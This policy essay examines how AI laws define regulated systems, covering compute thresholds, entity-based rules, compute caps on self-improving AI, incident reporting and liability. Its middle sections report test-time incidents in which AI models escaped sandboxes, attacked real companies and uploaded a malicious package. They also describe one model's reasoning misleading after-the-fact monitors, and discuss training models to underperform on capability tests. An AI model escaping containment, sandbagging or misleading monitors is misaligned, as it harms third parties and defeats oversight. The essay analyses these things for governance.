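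The AI Act also contains a definition that changes as the most advanced models improve. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut by showing that its model is less capable. The Center for Data Innovation praises this approach because it keeps the category small. Like any threshold that follows the most advanced models, it has the weakness that a model can drop out of the category without becoming any safer.

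*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that the number added will grow each year. A moving threshold that covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year, keeping the regulator's workload steady. But developers would need to know the size of the largest run, which a rival may keep secret, so the regulator would have to publish a figure at fixed intervals.

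In California, officials can only recommend changes. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. Legislators later chose to remove a similar power for the attorney general from SB 53. Leaving the decision to the legislature is democratic but slow. If the Department of Technology recommends a new threshold on January 1, 2027, and the legislature agrees that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. Even if efficiency only triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability will have fallen by two-thirds between the recommendation and the change.

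The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* doesn't include "foundation model" among the terms the department must reconsider in its annual review, and it requires the definition of a frontier model to apply to *foundation models* at the frontier. The department can therefore propose a different number every year, but its instructions don't require it to consider whether a robot controller or a collection of specialist models should count.

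### California's criteria applied

The department's three criteria (advance knowledge, simplicity and outside verification) make sense for any law that carries penalties. Each way of defining the regulated model does well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

| Way of defining the model | Can a developer know in advance? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training | Fairly, apart from disputes over what to count | With access to company records |
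| General wording, as in Article 3(63) | Roughly, from the design | No | They can test the model but may disagree |
| Capability tests | After training, but before release | No | Yes, if they have access to the model |
| Designation by an agency | No | Yes, once the agency has decided | Yes, if the agency publishes its reasons |

The statute's criterion is whether people can know, before they begin "to train or deploy" a model, if the law will apply to them. Including deployment favors capability tests, because a developer can run them before release. But the tests come too late for any duty that applies during training, such as protecting the weights or reporting an escape from a test environment.

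The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would cover a small model that learns efficiently, which a compute threshold misses. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it. Suppose developers release 3,000 models a year and a full set of tests costs $200,000 per model. Testing all of them would cost $600 million, whereas testing the 30 largest would cost $6 million.

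Developers could also respond to a capability test by training a model to do badly on it, which does little harm to the product if customers never ask for the abilities being tested. Staying under a compute threshold, by contrast, means using less compute, which usually makes the product worse. Independent testers could make cheating harder. California has recently passed SB 813, on organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and the Governor has ordered agencies to speed up work on both. If a model keeps learning after it is tested, even an honest test will understate what it can later do, unless the testers also measure how quickly it learns.

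### The dispute over compute thresholds in 2026

In June 2026, Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, disagreed about whether laws should use compute thresholds at all. Achiam argued against them, and Shavit defended them as a protection for small developers.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay that resurfaced in the dispute, sets out the argument for protection more fully. It is concerned with dangers that no model poses yet but that the next generation might. Like Heim and Koessler, it treats compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to test. It argues that without a threshold, all start-ups would have to pay for tests that nearly all their models would pass. Alternatives such as the number of users are less closely related to ability, and nobody can measure them until the model is in use. To answer the objection that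 reasoning models gain ability in other ways, Transformer suggests also counting reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold. It admits that this last clause is "a bit of a fudge", and a regulator would have to go back to testing small models to apply it.

In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones may prove just as dangerous. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that thresholds reward developers for using less compute, while start-ups, universities and Chinese companies already have to economise because they have so little. Both groups look for more efficient methods, and many of these become public. Regulation probably adds little to this pressure, since compute is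 already expensive, but the methods do let more capable models fall below the threshold.

David Sacks shares Shavit's concern for small companies but uses it against a specific threshold. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted his prediction that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Kumar and Manning's forecast gives some support to "eventually", although a few large companies may account for many of the models it predicts. Sacks's objection applies to a low, fixed threshold and doesn't show that a law without a threshold would treat start-ups better.

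Achiam's position is harder to answer if small developers can build dangerous models. A compute threshold exempts them because their training runs are small, which is harmless only while small runs produce weak models. That was largely true in 2024. The small efficient learner would make it false, and the exemption would then protect the developer while leaving the public at risk. A legislature that wants to spare small companies for economic reasons can exempt them openly by revenue, as the investment firm a16z recommends, and use compute only to decide which models to examine first.

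### Where a law needs a number

A law can describe the harm it is meant to prevent without mentioning any technology. The numbers in SB 53's definition of a catastrophe refer to casualties and dollars, so they don't become outdated when someone invents a better training method. A ban on misleading the public can also be technology-neutral. So can duties that arise after an event, such as reporting an incident, because by then the developer knows what has happened.

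The description of the regulated system can also be much more neutral. A statute could cover any AI system that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, *or can learn to perform them after release*, whatever form its output takes and however many models it contains. This definition would include the robot controller, the specialists and the apprentice, but also thousands of harmless products, so the statute would need another criterion to determine who has to write a safety framework or pay for outside tests.

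Those expensive duties need a numerical threshold because they apply before anything has gone wrong and developers have to budget for them. In Europe, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and it would be unfair to fine a company that much over a disagreement with a regulator about what "significant generality" means. For now, training compute is still the most practical measure for a first filter, provided that an agency can designate models the filter misses.

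The compute threshold belongs in a schedule that the agency can change within limits set by the legislature, say between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Ohm's argument is a reason to have it expire every two years as well, so that somebody has to defend it each time. The statute would then have to state what applies if nobody renews or replaces it. If the threshold disappeared, companies would gain by delaying its replacement, whereas an automatic drop to a tenth of the old figure would give them a reason to take part in the review.

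California's recommendations of November 2026 will test the limits of neutral wording. They would give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". That description names no architecture and would fit all four imagined systems. Read literally, however, it would not cover a company where an employee's only role is to approve each new design. The state also has yet to choose what quantity to cap.

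## Regulating the developer instead of the model

A law that regulates companies only has to identify those companies. It doesn't have to decide whether a robot controller is general enough, or whether 2,000 specialists form one model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed this approach for the companies that build the most powerful AI. Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Dean Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper and now works at OpenAI.

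### A trigger based on research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, $1 billion pays for about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, and the statute would cover the company whether it used them for one large run or a thousand small ones. The $1 billion threshold is only an illustration, and a legislature could count only spending on computing.

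One argument for regulating the developer is that training compute is getting harder to define. Suppose a developer uses a model above the compute threshold to find a more efficient architecture, then uses that architecture to train a small model below the threshold. A legislature that relies on compute would have to decide whether the rules for the large model also apply to the small one and its successors. Continual learning raises a similar problem. If all the computation a continually learning model uses while serving customers counted as training, almost any popular model would eventually pass the threshold, and the threshold would no longer identify the most capable models.

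Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A spy may steal a training method, or a disloyal employee may sabotage the company's monitoring. A capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens may work with a weaker model that knows about them. Rules about the properties of a single model would miss these dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject dangerous abilities as a trigger for regulation, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

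They compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so American law regulates much of finance through the institution. What a drug maker does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes that medicine more dangerous, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. A model that keeps learning on its maker's servers is more like the bank's product.

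The duties could range from publishing basic facts to undergoing constant inspections, as nuclear power plants do. In between, a company might have to adopt a risk management plan, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors before its riskiest decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan say some transparency is warranted but don't otherwise choose among these options.

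The hypothetical assistant that learns every night would be much easier to regulate this way, because nobody would have to decide which of its 365 versions a year is "new". The developer would regularly report on major new abilities and dangerous tendencies in all its systems. Between these reports, it would also report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

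A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the trick would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

But the sample wording is less neutral than the idea behind it. It covers work on models trained on "extensive, diverse datasets", particularly deep neural networks or comparable designs. Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, could pass the spending test within a year. However, its systems learn by trial and error, so its lawyers could argue that the systems aren't trained on a dataset.

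### Company duties in existing law

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise, which they call a sensible intermediate step. A company with at least one very large model would fall under the law, and its duties would then concern its conduct as a company. California's SB 53, which became law nearly three months after their paper, partly follows this pattern. It has a revenue test, protects employees who report dangers, and requires large developers to assess the risks of their internal use of AI. According to the National Law Review, developers must send that assessment to the state every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. But the law's transparency reports still cover one frontier model at a time.

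An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement in response to opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

A year later the state proposed bringing back outside checks in a stronger form. Its report of November 18 drew on advice from four experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. Under SB 53, each large company writes its own safety framework. The Governor of California now recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that independent testers check their work throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also report more kinds of incident and prepare a verified way to shut down their models, which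 the state could order them to use in an emergency. The state could also cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

The legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

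Testing during training would have covered the unreleased OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and testing during deployment suits models that change after release. A shutdown order is more limited, because the developer can't shut down a copy on a customer's laptop. If a million customers each had their own copy that kept learning on the company's servers, the state would also need to decide whether to stop all the copies or only the dangerous ones.

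### Independent verification bodies

Independent testing requires testers whom the state trusts. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by January 1, 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may carry out audits under the law. Both laws define these audits as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition suits company-level regulation because an auditor can examine how a company approves updates without testing each update.

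*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood in July. A new commission would publish minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that do substantially better, and would review both at least once a year. The advanced standards would have to address whether a system needs monitoring or periodic reassessment after release. Verification organizations would be auditors qualified to apply the advanced standards.

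That version did not require developers to hire an auditor or make them liable merely for missing a standard. The law therefore creates a supply of qualified auditors, and the November recommendations would create demand for them. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws because it expects them to conflict with national and international standards still being prepared. OpenAI supported both laws.

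The committee also quotes a proposal Anthropic published in June. Developers covered by it would regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would get access to the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models and publish a review. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report are an early, voluntary version of this.

Federal officials are considering another way to regulate developers, a self-regulatory organization like those in finance. According to Lawfare, the organization's rules would legally bind all frontier developers, and a company could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect such a body either to come under the industry's control or to stifle the industry.

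### Accounts of how a company uses its computing

An auditor can also check how much of its computing a company uses to make AI more capable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed in August that the government set minimum shares for other purposes, for instance 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so any work there that made AI more capable would also help their rivals. This is meant to spare auditors from judging whether a project is really about safety.

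Dean and Larsen, who also worked on that proposal, developed the accounting in November. They illustrate it with an imaginary company that is not slowing down.

| Use of computing | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers, with the results fed back into training | 2% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
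| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows count as work on capabilities and total 66%. In their example of a company that does slow down, that share falls to 20%, and the share for serving customers rises to 51%.

How much time such a cut would gain depends on how fast the company's total computing power grows. Suppose it doubles every seven months, as the capacity of the largest data centre has. Suppose also that the company's progress depends only on all the research computing it has ever done, of which it had always used 66% until the cut. An ability that was six months away would then take about 13 months. For more distant abilities, the delay would approach

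7 × log₂(66/20) ≈ 12 months,

but it would never exceed that, because a fixed share of a doubling total also doubles. The real delay would be longer if better models speed up research, since the company would get those models later too. It would be shorter if the company cut its least useful experiments first.

Dean and Larsen admit that simple accounts are not robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means percentage points of the total, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%. They worry most about computing missing from the company's records and about capabilities research labelled as something else. To help outsiders spot mislabelled research, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 of the supposedly harmless projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use. If 5% of the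 computing labelled harmless were really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include some of it about 79% of the time, though outsiders would still have to recognize it from the description.

### The bill by Bonta and Becker

On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that leading developers would have to publish monthly figures on how much computing they use for safety and for new capabilities, and that independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would cap the share of computing a company could use for recursive self-improvement and make the company wait before using a new model internally to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.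 Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories "moving fastest", but he has not named them.

Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes more conditional limits, under which the office could intervene only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then also require companies to use a minimum share of their computing to reduce risks.

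Two companion bills by State Senator Jerry McNerney would temporarily pause work on recursive self-improvement and require continuous oversight by the evaluators that SB 813 provides for. Representative Ro Khanna plans a federal bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

The bill by Bonta and Becker will need a workable definition of recursive self-improvement. Ziosi and colleagues use the term for the point at which AI *fully* automates AI research. Their definition, like the governor's description, would leave out a company where a person still approves each step. Dean and Larsen avoid the problem by counting all research that makes AI more capable, whether people or AI systems do it.

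### What a limit on research computing still assumes

A cap on a company's share of computing doesn't depend on a single big training run, because it would also count the computing used for experiments, synthetic data and internal coding agents. A developer couldn't get around the cap by splitting a large project into small ones or by distilling a large model into a small one.

But the cap works only as long as progress needs computing power. If a few researchers found a method ten times as efficient, a company limited to 20% of its computing capacity could do what once took twice its full capacity. A cap would also give every company a stronger reason to look for such methods. The quarterly reviews help only if the state notices the improvement, so Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure models' abilities and adjust the shares accordingly.

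Continual learning would also change how a company's computing is counted. In the table, only 2% of computing both serves customers and feeds back into training. If the company that had slowed down began to train on everything its customers did, the 51% of its computing that it uses to serve them would also count as work on capabilities, bringing the total to 71%. To stay under a 20% cap, it would have to stop most of this learning. A company whose assistant stored notes instead might stay under the cap, because Dean and Larsen's definition covers results that a company trains on "or similar", and it is debatable whether a note qualifies.

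A waiting period is also hard to apply to systems that keep learning. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If each new model takes three months to build and must then wait nine months before it can help with the next, a company can complete the cycle once a year instead of four times. A model that keeps learning never finishes training, so the rule would have to apply to each saved checkpoint. The company could then use a nine-month-old checkpoint for research while customers used the current version.

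### A small firm with an efficient method

The small efficient learner, one of the four imagined systems, took 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which costs about $70,000 at the assumed price. If its developer has a research budget of $20 million a year, that is a fiftieth of the amount in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute. The firm also would not be among the five laboratories Becker has in mind, at least until others learned what it had built.

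Caputo (2025) traces regulators' focus on large companies to the period when progress came from ever larger pretraining runs. Regulators could track the resources those runs needed, roughly predict what the next model could do, and place the burden of compliance on companies that could bear it. If small runs can produce equally capable models, a company's size is no longer a good guide to how dangerous its models are.

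Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would then cover too little. If a manageable number of smaller firms built the dangerous systems, a separate set of rules might cover them. If dangerous systems spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, because strict limits on who may own a powerful model could threaten personal liberty and might not work. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risks. They maintain that the largest companies would still need special rules because they would have the most capable systems. That is plausible, since a large company can apply the same efficient method with far more computing power. But if a small firm's model can already help someone build a biological weapon, stricter rules for a larger competitor don't make the small firm's model safer.

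A firm that wants to grow may meet the spending threshold quite soon, because a model that good would attract investors. The statute would cover the firm as soon as it *planned* to spend $1 billion in a year. A firm that published its weights and method might never spend that much, and a rule on companies would have little effect on the thousands of people who could then use the published weights and method.

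California's proposed standards for "all" AI companies could narrow the gap. A legislature could impose a few cheap duties on every developer, such as reporting incidents, and let an agency impose the expensive ones on a firm of any size, as the European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold. The agency would still need someone to tell it about the firm.

### Users who change a released model

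Regulating large developers makes sense partly because the people who understand a model best also control it. Wilf-Townsend objects that continual learning could separate understanding from control. A developer may follow every rule while it builds and tests a model, but the important changes may come afterwards. For example, daily use by chemists at a drug company might make a model better at work that also helps to build a biological weapon, although nobody intended this. Rules on the developer's conduct before release would not cover that change. Wilf-Townsend presents this as a difficulty for the approach rather than a refutation, and still sees many other reasons to regulate companies.

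The objection is weakest if the chemists' copy runs on the developer's servers. The developer then operates the learning system, so a law governing its conduct could require it to test a sample of copies every quarter and pause learning in any copy that became dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is compatible with this, because they think safety needs continuous monitoring. They expect the most widely used systems to remain largely under the leading companies' control. If they are right, company-level rules can handle a good deal of continual learning.

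If the drug company runs the model itself, the developer can no longer test it. The law could then regulate how the model is allowed to learn, one response Wilf-Townsend considers. It could require the developer to run sandbox trials with simulated customers, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. The developer would run them for each learning procedure it sold, perhaps two or three, instead of for each of a million copies. This would also intrude less on privacy than continuous monitoring, because nobody would need to read the chemists' records.

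A skilled user with the weights could still replace the approved learning procedure with another. Restrictions could also block useful learning. One that kept a model from getting better at dangerous chemistry would probably make it less useful to the drug company too. The developer might offer that kind of learning only to vetted customers on its own servers, where it could keep testing their copies.

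A legislature could also place duties on companies between the model's developer and its users, such as the software company that adapts a model for insurance agents in Wilf-Townsend's earlier example. That company may spend only a few million dollars a year on AI, so a $1 billion spending threshold would not cover it. Liability law addresses who should pay when the adapted model causes harm.

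## Rules triggered by what a system does

Rules triggered by what an AI system does should survive a change of architecture better than most. A court deciding who pays for an injury doesn't need to know how much computation went into the system or where it stores what it has learned. Neither does an agency that collects accident reports, or a laboratory that refuses to make the DNA of a dangerous virus. But legislators have made some of these rules depend on a compute threshold.

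### Incident reports in California, New York and the EU

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same four definitions of an incident and the same 24-hour rule, but its ordinary deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has.

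The European AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

| What happens | California | New York | EU, under the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person dies | 15 days, if the death follows from weight theft or loss of control | 72 hours, on the same condition | 10 days |
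| A model breaks into a company and copies its data | Usually no report | Usually no report | 5 days, if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A model disrupts a power grid, injuring nobody | 15 days, if damage exceeds $1 billion | 72 hours, on the same condition | 2 days, if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| A model illegally discriminates | No report | No report | 15 days, if it infringes fundamental-rights law |

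The definitions of harm matter more than the reporting deadlines. A New York developer must report five times as fast as a Californian one, but the two states use the same short list of events. Both laws also cover only frontier models, so even a duty triggered by harm depends on the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the small efficient learner escaped its developer's control and injured someone, neither state would require a report. Among the developers that must report, California penalizes only those with more than $500 million in revenue for failing to do so.

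### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident on July 21, 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own tests, and it published its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or other production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

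Staff began the search on July 23 and had found the three incidents by the next day. They notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published their account on July 30. The earliest of the three dated from April. A fourth, from January, was not found until August, and Anthropic disclosed it in September, about eight months after it happened.

Meta confirmed a similar case, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google later confirmed one too, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

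Anthropic's July post mentions no legal duty to disclose. California's law probably imposed none, because the harm was too small, as in the Hugging Face case. It probably didn't require disclosure in Meta's and Google's cases either, unless they caused much greater harm than anyone has reported. The European Code arguably covers such attacks, though it is less clear whether it covers a model still in testing. Data-breach laws mostly place the duty to notify on the organization that holds the data, but the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

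If all three sets of rules had applied, and their deadlines had been counted from July 24, Anthropic would have had until July 27 in New York, July 29 in the EU and August 8 in California. None of these deadlines would have led to earlier discovery of the January incident, because each starts when a company becomes aware of a problem. A short deadline may even discourage a company from looking for problems. Requiring companies to search their test records regularly would probably achieve more than cutting a deadline from 15 days to three.

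First reports can also be wrong about the cause. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been told they had no internet access and apparently believed it. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way about evidence that their surroundings were real, and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued its attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Both states allow but do not require a developer to amend a report when it learns more.

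Noticing an incident is harder still if the model's written reasoning misleads the monitor. Anthropic found that monitors that read this reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

A model that keeps learning is also harder to investigate, because it may have changed by the time anyone examines it. Anthropic could rerun Mythos 5 because the weights hadn't changed. The law could require companies to keep earlier versions of a learning model, as aircraft carry flight recorders. For a customer with a 200-megabyte adapter, 90 daily versions would take up 18 gigabytes, and for a million such customers, 18 petabytes. Companies could store that much on their servers, though it would be expensive. If the model ran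 on a user's own machine, the owner could delete the earlier versions.

### Who should pay when use makes a model discriminate

In Wilf-Townsend's example, the developer, the software company that adapted the model, and the insurance agent who used it might each have to pay for the resulting discrimination. Suppose the agent's copy recommends rejecting 15% of Black applicants but 10% of white applicants with the same risks. An agent with 40 Black applicants a year would see about six rejections instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance.

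If the developer has to pay, it has reason to test its learning procedure over months of simulated use and to keep customers' copies where it can examine them. But it also has reason to switch off learning altogether, because it would pay for every customer's mistakes and receive only part of the benefit. The agent would have little reason to report odd recommendations.

The software company knows more about insurance law than the developer and more about models than the agent. Making it pay would encourage it to test each copy every month with, say, 10,000 pairs of invented applications that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's race. Such a test would reveal far more than the agent could learn from 40 real customers. But a small company might not be able to pay a large judgment, and its owners could move the risky business into a subsidiary with few assets. American courts are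 already considering similar claims against software companies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a maker of hiring software could face a discrimination claim as an agent of the employers who used it.

Making the insurance agent pay gives the agent a reason to use the system carefully and to complain promptly about problems. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users liable when they deliberately change a model to do something illegal, but warns that they may be hard to find or too poor to pay. Liability works badly for accidental changes, because the agent can hardly detect them. If it depended on what the agent knew, the agent would even have a reason not to test the system. Fear of liability could also deter honest people from using a learning system.

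A court or legislature can divide the cost. When a copy hosted by the software company changes by accident, the company should probably pay first, since it can run the most useful tests. It could then recover money from the developer if the same learning procedure had caused the same fault for many customers, or from the agent if the agent had switched off the tests. If the copy runs on the agent's own computer, the software company can't test it, but a court could still consider whether the company supplied a test the agent could run.

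### Product liability for products that learn

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, and courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within their control, or from a missing safety update. Control can include the ability to supply updates, so a manufacturer may remain responsible for a product that runs in someone's home.

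A household robot might be safe when sold but learn from its hurried owner to carry hot pans too fast, and burn a visitor. Its maker could well be liable. If another company had substantially modified the robot outside the maker's control and then sold it, that company would count as the manufacturer. The owner normally wouldn't, because teaching a robot at home doesn't put it on the market. If the visitor has trouble proving what went wrong inside the robot, the directive lets courts presume that it was defective or that the defect caused the burn, provided the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

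The directive would not help the rejected insurance applicant, who would have to rely on anti-discrimination law. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to private property and lost personal data files, and according to its preamble, discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability. Unless a member state has excluded the defence, a manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A manufacturer has reason to use this defence when its system learns unpredictably. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

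American product liability is mostly state law. The usual test is whether a product was defective when it left the seller, which suits a model that stays fixed after sale better than one that keeps learning. Whether software counts as a product is also unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot made by Character.AI to proceed.

### Fixing an agent's authority outside the model

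Liability changes what people do by making them pay afterwards, whereas a limit on a system's permissions can stop an action before it happens. Such a limit also doesn't require anyone to predict what the system will learn. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for robots that keep learning.

The operator first writes a "boundary contract", a machine-readable record of what the robot is for, what it must never do, which bodies it may control and who may change these terms. Software then publishes a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anybody alters the record. A separate program intercepts every action the robot proposes, works out what the action would read, change or spend, and blocks anything outside the contract.

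Within those limits, the robot can learn freely, and a log records the changes. It may learn that a glass shelf bends and that it should grip lower down. If it generalizes this into a rule that it may exceed its grip limits whenever it is uncertain, the program should block the resulting actions. To widen the robot's authority, the operator must sign a new contract with a cryptographic key, which produces a new public hash. The hash identifies what the robot may do, so it remains valid when the weights change.

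Qin and colleagues tested several monitoring programs against 32 disguised attempts to exceed a limit. A monitor that checked only the names of actions let through 75% of the attempts, while one that tracked what each action touched let through none. They also tried teaching limits to the models directly. Small models became more cautious in general instead of learning the particular rule, and the taught rule didn't change the choices of two leading models. These results support keeping the limits outside the model.

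The result is encouraging, but the tests took place in software with a restricted set of actions, and no program can work out the effects of every possible action in advance. Qin and colleagues, who built the systems they describe, know of no test that follows one robot through its whole working life. The operator is another weak point. If 500 robots each request wider authority twice a day, and each request takes three minutes to consider, the operator would have 50 hours of decisions to make every day and would soon approve requests without reading them.

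The 2026 break-ins show the difference between stating a limit and enforcing one. Anthropic's prompts told the models they had no internet access, but the connection was open, and no prompt listed the systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the isolation must also be secure, as OpenAI's models escaped theirs through an unknown software flaw. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan of the cybersecurity firm NyxLab says governance is increasingly about what authority an AI has and which of its actions need approval.

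Permission limits don't stop harm done through permitted actions. The insurance assistant is allowed to recommend rejecting an applicant, and each recommendation looks normal, so a monitor that checks actions one at a time would not detect a problem. The limits also don't protect the public from an owner who controls the permissions, such as a criminal who runs a model at home and can authorize it to do anything.

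### Protection for employees who report dangers

Employees may know about a problem long before it causes a reportable incident. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell an employee who uses it each month what they have done about the report.

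This part of SB 53 depends less on compute than the rest. It covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An employee could therefore report a danger from a smaller Claude model, even though Anthropic would have no duty to report an incident involving that model.

But the protection has gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer outside that group who notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people with the relevant authority inside the company, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. Staff at the insurance software company wouldn't qualify either, because their employer isn't a frontier developer. New York's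 final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Whistleblowing also depends on a developer having employees who can see what its systems do. If a million copies of a system learn on private computers, no employee sees most of the changes.

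### Preparing for attacks that get through

Some defences work even if nobody can identify the model or its owner. Goemans and colleagues call them societal resilience, and recommend them alongside controls on AI because those controls may fail or take too long to develop.

A software patch protects a hospital whether a hacker uses a language model, a new kind of AI or no AI at all, but only once the hospital installs it. In March 2017, Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack, two months before the attack spread around the world. Britain's National Audit Office, in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), found that the attack disrupted at least a third of English hospital trusts. The health department had an emergency plan for cyberattacks but had not tested it locally, so hospitals were unsure who was in charge. If AI can turn a published fix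 into a working attack within hours or days, two months is far too long to wait before installing it. Governments could pay for faster patching in hospitals and water companies, and rehearse running them without computers.

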